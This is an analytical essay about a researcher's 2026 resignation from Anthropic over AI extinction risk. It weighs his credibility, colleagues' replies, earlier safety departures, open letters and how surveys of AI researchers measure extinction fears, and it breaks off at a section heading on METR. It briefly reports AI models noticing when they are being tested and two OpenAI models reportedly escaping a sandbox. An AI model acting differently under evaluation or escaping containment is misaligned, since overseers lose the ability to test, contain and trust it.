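Jacob Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. At both companies he researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. That work makes models more capable, so it would have shown him how fast they were improving, but controlling them was mostly other people's job.

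Coxon announced his resignation in a seven-post thread, which paddo (2026) quotes at some length in *I Agree With Jacob*. Besides the line about killing us all, he wrote that executives "express fear privately" and use milder words with reporters. He thought that Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He complained that the safety work at both companies couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he didn't call that work fake.

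Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, only that he feared it would have to cut corners later. His testimony about Anthropic is therefore mostly a report of what people there believed and a prediction of where the race would lead, rather than an account of wrongdoing.

Sources conflict on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which a reader could easily take to mean a long stay at each. Paddo gives four months but also, citing the Daily Caller, a start date in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. Other critics say six weeks. Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months short of the six that employees must stay before their stock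 vests (becomes theirs to keep). His figures are consistent and he was in a position to know, so he probably started in early May.

The value of what Coxon gave up is harder to establish, because Axios reported no dollar figure. Andrew Ho, who worked at OpenAI for eight months, holds about $700,000 of its equity, according to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026). At that rate, six months' equity would be worth about $525,000. This is a rough estimate, because Coxon worked for a different company on terms he hasn't published, and the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. If he had stayed until early November, he would have owned shares just before Anthropic's began trading on the 19th.

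If Coxon had waited two months, he could have had both the shares and the audience. A person who cared only about money and fame would probably have waited, which is a good reason to think he meant what he wrote. But the sacrifice gave him credibility, which is useful to someone about to become a campaigner, because he could now say that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked for most of the three years, and it may well be worth more than what he gave up. He would lose money if his warning scared investors away from OpenAI, but gain if critics are right that talk of doom helps to sell AI.

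Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. According to paddo, the Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo infers a press embargo, meaning that the Journal got the story early and agreed to hold it until a set time. This shows that Coxon planned his exit and wanted many people to hear about it. Anybody who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone by 2030 would want that too, so the planning tells us little about his sincerity. It would matter more if someone else had written his claims or paid him to make them. Paddo calls the allegations about money from safety advocates thin but says nobody has answered them.

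Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who opposes the movement to halt AI, makes the fullest version of those allegations in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from funds linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many people in it see AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that finances much of effective altruism, though Goertzel concedes that the records no longer seem to be public. Goertzel concludes that Coxon feared AI before he worked on a frontier model.

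A fellowship and a scholarship don't prove what Coxon believed in 2021. But if Goertzel is right, Coxon is more likely to be sincere, because he didn't invent his fear for the occasion. Goertzel himself thinks the fear "seems heartfelt". If he is right, though, the fear is also weaker evidence of danger, because someone who was afraid before joining a lab and is still afraid on leaving has shown only that nothing inside reassured them enough to change their mind. The fear of an employee who arrived confident would be much stronger evidence.

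Coxon's claims about timing may owe more to his work. He told the Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, as Parekh reported. He also told Axios that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", an observation from his job that other researchers can check.

### What the replies confirmed

Coxon was one person describing the beliefs of thousands. Former employees have given similar warnings before and been wrong. Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about an engineer who had left OpenAI certain that it was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

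Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed that their colleagues hold the belief. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

The replies from OpenAI were less specific. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this was "a time that calls for extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Paddo counts Pachocki among the people whose confirmation turned a resignation into a disclosure, but someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could also call for extreme caution. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Paul Christiano,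 the new member of OpenAI's board, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

Given these replies, it would be unreasonable to claim that Coxon made up the fear at Anthropic. Like the diary in the earlier calculation, the replies are evidence of sincerity but not of good judgment. We can't tell from them how many employees share the belief. Several of the people who replied also work together, so their replies are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

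The replies also didn't confirm Coxon's most newsworthy claim, that executives are more frightened in private than they admit. Marks's remark that senior employees are generally more worried fits that claim, but it doesn't imply that they hide their worry. Amodei had been saying publicly for a year that there was a 25% chance of a very bad outcome. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

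Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and is not clearly on track to have one, is better evidence than his 10% estimate, which got the headlines. As head of alignment science, he should know whether his company has a plan, whereas nobody is an expert on the probability of human extinction. The admission was also awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and officially responded to Coxon by praising its own safeguards. The admission doesn't show that alignment is impossible, or that superintelligence is near enough for the missing plan to matter soon.

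Paddo emphasizes that nobody senior said Coxon was wrong, and borrows Zvi Mowshowitz's explanation that this was a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief to themselves begin to voice it once others do. Lichtenberg raises the possibility of an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgment and copy those who have already spoken. Neither explanation fits Hubinger or Amodei very well, because Hubinger had worked on these risks at MIRI before he joined Anthropic and Amodei's estimates were already public. Either might fit employees who had never spoken about the subject before that week, but an outsider can't easily tell which one does.

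### What earlier departures cost

Coxon was repeating what more senior people had said when they left. Lichtenberg counts at least four notable exits or mass statements over safety between 2023 and Coxon's resignation. They differ a good deal in what the people involved gave up and warned about.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. He was 75 and already among the most honored people in his field, so he probably gave up little by leaving. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did, and that part of him regretted his life's work. This testimony is more valuable as evidence than his resignation, because scientists seldom have a motive to disparage their own greatest achievement. Hinton had also changed his mind, which is evidence a lifelong believer in the danger cannot offer.

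Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest financial sacrifice. He worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, and left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened to take back vested equity from anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI let him keep the equity after a public outcry, but his refusal is still evidence of his beliefs because he expected to lose the money when he made the choice. Few people who thought AI was harmless would pay so much for the right to criticize an AI company. Someone who hated gag clauses might, though, so the sacrifice doesn't show precisely how dangerous he thought AI was.

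Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month (Fortune, 2024). Someone who moves promptly to a competitor gives up much less by resigning and has a reason to find fault with the old employer. Leike's choices suggest that he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety but still considered work at a frontier lab worthwhile, whereas Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left that May amid disputes over safety, but a month later he co-founded a company to build a safe superintelligence, so neither departure supports the view that nobody should build one.

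Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Mrinank Sharma, who had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. He had presumably vested a good deal of equity by then. He was clearly troubled, but his letter, which was full of poetry, said that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was one. People who quote it as a warning of extinction by AI are reading a good deal into it.

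Axios drew a similar contrast between Coxon and other researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. That description probably fits Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026. People whose stock has vested lose less money by leaving, but after years at a company they also have more to report. Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares when he left after four months, so his sacrifice was more visible, but he had seen less of the company.

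In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Lawmakers could use this testimony more easily than a probability of doom, because they can compare a lab's procedures with a nuclear plant's without first deciding whether extinction is likely.

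People who resign also gain things, which should be weighed against what they give up. Coxon got a worldwide audience, and on 9 November he appeared at a Stanford event listed in Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance*. He has talked about becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditor of AI companies, and Gizmodo said he would have more career options than he had a week earlier. Commentary and auditing probably pay less than pretraining research. He also couldn't have counted on the attention, since Sharma's resignation seven months before had drawn roughly 1 million views, less than a hundredth of what Coxon's did. Anyone judging his motives should consider the audience he could reasonably have expected, which was far smaller than the one he got.

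### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", as did his chief executive, Amodei. The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki. Parekh names Coxon and Amodei among the signatories.

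The letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, so headlines about a "slowdown" went further than its request. In June Anthropic had said that the industry needed a brake pedal, and the letter in effect asked the government to help build one. But signers disagreed about when to use it. In September Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Because both signed, a signature alone isn't evidence that someone holds either position. Marks wants to slow down, but the evidence for that is what Marks has written separately.

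Signing also carried little personal risk. Companies endorsed the letter within a day, and an Anthropic employee whose chief executive had signed may have found it easier to join in than to explain a refusal. Signatures from senior employees are not much better evidence, because a co-founder knows more about the company's plans than a new engineer but also gains more if the government slows down competitors. The signatures are good evidence that people at these companies, including some at the very top, wanted the government to be able to pace AI, but much weaker evidence of how likely those people think extinction is.

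Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so the letter's 1,100 signers would be about 21% of the workforce even if no other company's staff counted. If the other companies together employed twice as many people as Anthropic, the signers would be about 7% of all employees. These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whom hardly anyone has in mind when they talk about "the people building AI". The share among researchers could be several times higher. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, thought it too weak, disliked petitions or never opened the email.

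### Why other employees stay silent

Until May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was almost no evidence of what they believed, because the non-disparagement agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign was standard. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that month, Sam Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreement. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said the company would not enforce them.

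In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four of the current OpenAI employees. The letter noted that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried the signers involved no lawbreaking.

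Two years later, more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier". More employees may have become worried, or speaking out may have become safer. The second letter also asked the government for something company leaders wanted too, whereas the first criticized the companies.

The law now gives some of these employees narrow protection. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on it. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably falls outside that group, and the law doesn't cover posts on X. Since Anthropic listed its shares, its employees also have the federal protection for staff of public companies who report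 securities fraud to regulators or supervisors. That could help an employee who thinks the company is misleading investors about risk, but it would do little for one who objects to the company taking a terrible risk it has described accurately.

Confidentiality agreements also restrict what people can disclose. A former employee can usually say "I am frightened" but can't publish the unreleased test result that frightened them. The public then hears the conclusion without the private evidence that would have made it most informative.

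Money also discourages criticism. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If the newer half arrived at a steady rate, about a third of the staff have been there for less than six months. By Coxon's account of the rules, they have no vested shares and would lose their whole grant if the company fired them. (His own four months there also look less unusual given that median.) People who have left may still hold shares they can't sell, as Ho does, which gives them a reason not to damage their former employer.

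Worried employees may also stay quiet because they hope to do more good from inside. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group within effective altruism, has for years encouraged people to take jobs at frontier labs and change the labs from within. Anyone following that advice has a reason to keep their managers' trust, so resignations and public posts probably understate how many employees are afraid.

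Employees who aren't worried also have reasons to stay silent. It would have been odd for an engineer to contradict the head of alignment science about human extinction in the week when so many people were reading his post. People who leave because they are bored or have a better offer don't usually issue a statement about how safe they feel, and reporters probably wouldn't cover one if they did.

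For these reasons, the number of public resignations is a poor guide to opinion inside a company. Imagine two companies the size of Anthropic. At the first, 2% of the staff fear a catastrophe, and 5% of those people resign publicly over it each year. At the second, half of the staff fear one, but only 0.2% of those people resign publicly over it each year. Each company has about five such resignations a year, although fear is 25 times as common at the second. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to survey a random sample of employees, including those who had no plans to speak publicly.

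## Surveys and the question of whom “AI developers” covers

The subject of Samuel Marks's statement that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction" is what linguists call a generic plural. Sentences of this kind describe a group in general and allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is true although penguins don't, and an engineer who thinks AI is perfectly safe likewise doesn't refute Marks's statement.

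A generic statement, one that describes a group without saying how many of its members it covers, can be true even when most of them are exceptions. Ducks lay eggs, but only the adult females do. Most people would agree that mosquitoes carry malaria, although the great majority don't. We seem to accept such statements more readily when they describe something dangerous or striking, and a developer's fear of extinction is striking. Somebody could therefore say in good faith that AI developers fear extinction when only one in ten does, but a listener may take this to mean nearly all of them.

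Denying the sentence doesn't help, because "AI developers don't believe that AI could kill everyone" sounds like a claim that hardly any of them do. If the true share is 40%, both the sentence and its denial will mislead people, and two people who agree on the 40% could still argue about which is right.

Jacob Coxon's version, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, was about "the people building AI". That sounds closer to all of them, although people also use such phrases when they mean only a few members of a group. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes two sentences from Evan Hubinger's reply. The first begins "We really do earnestly believe", and the second, which gives the figure of more than 10%, begins "I personally think". The "we" covers only the claim that AI *could* kill everyone. Anyone who writes that Anthropic's researchers put the risk above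 10% is attributing Hubinger's personal estimate to the other researchers.

### Who counts as an AI developer

"AI developers" can refer to at least six groups. Executives are the easiest to study because there are few of them and they give interviews. They disagree with each other. Safety researchers, such as Hubinger and Marks, work on controlling AI, and many of them presumably took the job because they were already worried. Capabilities researchers, such as Coxon before he resigned, make the models more powerful and are probably the people most listeners imagine. Frontier labs also employ lawyers, salespeople and others who don't build models. Academic authors publish research on AI, usually without access to a lab's unreleased systems. The sixth group, rarely mentioned in the argument, is developers at Chinese companies, small firms, and companies that let anyone download their models.

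AI researchers in industry and academia don't always think alike, so what "AI researchers think" can depend on which group is asked. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a University College London survey of AI researchers. It found that 25% of those working in industry thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators. Because this question is about money, it may exaggerate how much the two groups differ on others.

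People who cite insiders' beliefs usually rely on the authority of the frontier labs, but they take their numbers from surveys of published researchers, most of whom presumably work elsewhere. Lists of names don't show how common a belief is within the labs. Zeteo promised nine experts in its headline, but nine people can show only that a belief exists at several companies. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) aren't a representative sample either, because they chose to sign.

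### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known numbers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and wrote to the roughly 20,000 whose contact details it could find. It offered payment, typically $50, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of about 15%. Nearly everyone who properly opened the survey answered at least a few questions. Grace and her colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

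Each respondent answered one of three questions about human extinction or disempowerment, assigned at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the third limited the first question to the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. Everyone also answered a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was again 5%.

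The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered each version of the question, so individual respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent. But the versions were assigned at random, so the wording probably made some difference, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to picture. People also tend to choose round numbers, and if many choose 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

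AI Impacts also compared respondents in industry and academia. Both groups gave medians of at least 5%, so the concern isn't confined to either. The industry median is not a figure for frontier labs, though, because "industry" in this survey means any company whose staff publish, and lab researchers whose employers keep their work confidential might not have been invited.

The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher among people who took their first degree in Asia, and they expected powerful AI sooner. This doesn't establish what Chinese developers think, because a first degree in Asia doesn't show where someone works now, and Asia is much bigger than China.

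The answers date from autumn 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median year by which respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The team also recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so some of that shift may not come from people changing their minds. The median estimates of extinction risk barely changed from 2016 to 2023, which suggests that published researchers can come to expect powerful AI much earlier without thinking it more dangerous. These surveys can't establish whether that has held since 2023, so the 5% can't be taken as what researchers believe today.

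### How the question changes the answer

The clearest wording effect in the 2023 survey is on timelines. Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave that a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents, who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave a 50% date of 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points to a similar gap. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AI that beats people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033.

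The answer format may matter even more. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers responded similarly, asking the question this way could reduce their 5% estimate to nearly zero.

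AI Impacts reasonably replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't, when we would expect them to have corrected an error that large. It adds that it knows of only one time researchers have observed the effect. These points seem enough to show that the 5% figure has some meaning, but not that it is usefully different from 3% or 8%.

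Some of the questions also told respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task would eventually exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to these in particular. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Answers based on that assumption are conditional, as Paul Christiano's warning was, so they can't be compared with Hubinger's 10%.

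UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words rather than giving probabilities. The UCL team reports "a very different story" from the familiar one of computer scientists fixated on extinction. Tech Brew reported that team members have also complained that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

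The UCL result is compatible with the 5% figure, because a researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The open question shows what is on researchers' minds, whereas the probability question asks them about extinction directly. The UCL survey is therefore good evidence that AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but poor evidence against the claim that they think it is possible. AI Impacts, which was defending its own survey, reports that the UCL survey had a 4% response rate, criticizes how the UCL team chose its population, and says the team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys.

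### Mean, median and share above a threshold

Even when everyone has answered the same question, there are several ways to summarize the answers. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of extinction: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The numbers are invented, but they resemble the real ones.

| Summary | Result | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of extinction |
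| Mean | 16.4% | AI researchers put extinction risk at one in six |
| Share giving at least 10% | 4 in 10 | Four in ten AI researchers see a 10% risk or worse |
| Share giving more than 10% | 3 in 10 | Most AI researchers put the risk at 10% or less |
| Share giving less than 50% | 9 in 10 | Nine in ten AI researchers expect us to survive |

All five headlines are accurate. The mean is three times the median because two people gave very high answers. If the most worried of the ten had answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.4%, but the median and both 10% shares would stay the same. The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" matters because one of the ten said exactly 10%, as many people do in real surveys.

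The 2023 survey shows the same pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got the basic version of the extinction question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance, and that a majority remained optimistic. An activist can therefore cite "up to half of AI researchers" and a skeptic "5%" without misquoting the survey.

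The best summary of the estimates depends on its purpose. The median describes the respondent in the middle of the group. The mean suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be the one worth listening to, because a randomly chosen respondent's estimate is, on average, the mean. An insurer would care about the mean, but it can be far from what a typical respondent believes.

Marks's sentence is about how common a belief is, so the share of researchers who hold it is the closest match. But calculating that share requires a probability threshold, and "could" doesn't specify one. Of the ten invented researchers, nine give extinction some chance above zero, six give it at least 5%, four at least 10% and one at least 50%. So "AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction" is true of 10% to 90% of them, depending on how much probability a listener thinks "could" requires.

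Surveys of timing involve even more choices. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), so the 2047 estimate depends partly on the analyst's choices.

### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, and critics suspect that the worried ones were more likely to. About half of the respondents gave extinction a probability of 5% or more. If people who hold that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they make up only a third of the researchers invited. That would be a large error, although a third of the field would still be a lot of people.

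AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that respondents who had given that subject little or very little thought, and so are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. An excess of worried respondents therefore doesn't explain the median, though it may have raised the mean.

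That comparison doesn't account for people who didn't respond because they disliked the questions. Dietterich read the questions and declined. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people might be 10% of those who didn't respond, or about 1,700 researchers, though AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and exactly half of everyone else would have said 5% or more, the overall share saying 5% or more would fall only from 50% to about 46%.

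Other biases are smaller or point the other way. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who got their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and were more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expected little progress in AI would probably have chosen another career, as might people who thought it was deadly.

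A 15% response rate isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. But a response rate is of little use without knowing whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't, which is sometimes obvious from how the organizers found them.

In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before meeting at the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

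| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders' median is five times that of the published researchers, as we would expect of people who have made their careers out of preventing the catastrophe in question. The figure is good evidence of what leaders of the AI safety movement think, but it would be absurd to report it as the opinion of AI experts in general.

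The Harvard audience, made up of people who had come to an event, was more pessimistic than the safety leaders. The paper attributes the gap between the audience and the 2023 researchers to self-selection, the added word "unimpeded", answers in bands rather than exact figures, and more than two years of progress in AI. Some of these explanations also apply to the comparison with the safety leaders. Still, the ranking fits poorly with the view that people get more frightened the closer they are to the technology.

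A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts looked at why they disagree and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Roughly, one group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The experts who were less familiar with concepts from AI safety research tended to be less concerned. This may be because the skeptics haven't done the reading, but it may also be because people who are already worried have more reason to do it, and people who find an argument silly seldom go on to learn its vocabulary. The 2023 survey also gives the finding only limited support, since respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject gave only somewhat higher figures.

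### The panel and its 23%

Most of these surveys question a group once. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, which makes it easier to tell whether a shift in the forecasts reflects people changing their minds. The panel began with 339 experts, whom its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute compares their answers with the public's. But economists don't build AI, so the panel's median isn't the opinion of AI developers in the ordinary sense.

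Its most quoted result changed meaning between the questionnaire and the headline. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. When the Institute launched the panel, it presented these predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It announced that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, with AI writing prize-worthy novels, doing years of research in days and developing new cures for cancer.

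The share of the panel that an expert expects to pick "rapid" as the nearest scenario is different from the probability that the expert gives that scenario. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be somewhere between the scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" as the nearest. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the rapid scenario comes true and everybody picks it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, though the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of coming true. We can't tell from the average how many experts were like the first and how many like the second.

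After a blogger called titotal and others objected, the Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario most closely mirrors the state of AI. This is accurate but very hard to read, which is probably why the simpler version stayed in use. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gave it as "only a 23% chance".

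Wladawsky-Berger also reports that the panel's answers varied widely. The most optimistic quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter forecast 10%. Reporting only the median would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. He also notes that the heads of frontier AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's median expert expected much less progress. A claim about how soon "AI experts" expect human-level AI therefore depends heavily on whether the term includes these executives.

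### How common the belief is inside the labs

None of these surveys drew a random sample of frontier lab employees, the people the appeal to insiders is about. Instead, we have the impressions of people who know them. Marks thinks senior employees are generally more worried, and Nathan Lambert of Interconnects isn't sure that the worried are a majority.

Those impressions are compatible. Suppose that a tenth of a lab's staff are senior, and that 70% of senior staff fear a catastrophe, compared with 30% of everyone else. Senior staff are then more than twice as likely to be afraid, as Marks's claim would suggest, but only 34% of all staff are afraid, so Lambert's doubt is also justified. An outsider who hears mostly from senior staff would put the share of all staff who are afraid at about 70%.

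Both observers also have a partial view. Marks leads a team that works on oversight, and probably talks most to people who think oversight matters. Lambert works outside the labs and relies partly on friends who also work outside them. It is hard to say which of them describes ordinary engineers more accurately.

If senior staff really are more worried, it may be because they have seen evidence that junior staff haven't, which would make their fear better evidence of danger. But senior staff also tend to have joined earlier, when a person had to take superintelligence seriously to want the job, whereas recent recruits may have come for the pay or the interesting work. If that explains the difference, senior staff's greater fear isn't better evidence of danger. A survey that recorded when people joined, as well as their rank, could help to separate the two explanations.

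Such a survey could be small. A random sample of 400 employees would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, provided nearly all of them answered, and would tell us more about how common the belief is than any number of volunteers. Employees would have to trust whoever ran the survey not to identify them, because engineers might hide their worry from an employer about to sell shares, or their lack of it from a boss who talks about extinction. The survey would also have to separate research staff from other employees and ask for a probability as well as a yes or no.

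### Reporting what a group believes

A claim about what AI developers believe should state who was surveyed, what they were asked, what proportion gave the reported answer and how much the answers varied. For example, a summary of the 2023 survey could say, "Of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Many gave much higher figures, and many gave figures close to zero." This is longer than "AI experts fear extinction", but it is specific enough for a reader to see what evidence would contradict it. Ideally, it would also include the survey's date and response rate.

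When writers describe a survey, they most often leave out the wording of the question. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want a slowdown because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power, and someone who fears extinction may still oppose one, so this result doesn't show that most AI researchers fear extinction.

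By the same standard, Marks's sentence would become something like this: "Several safety researchers at Anthropic, and one capabilities researcher who has left, say that they and many of their colleagues think AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. One of them puts the chance above 10% within ten years. They haven't said how many of their colleagues agree."

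## Whether insiders know better than informed outsiders

However many of Anthropic's researchers share Evan Hubinger's fear, their belief deserves special weight only if they know something a well-read outsider doesn't. On some subjects they clearly do, because they use models months before the public does, see results from models the company never releases, and talk every day to the people who train them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of how much this access matters, because we can compare what careful people concluded from the company's internal data with what others could conclude without it.

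### What METR saw inside Anthropic

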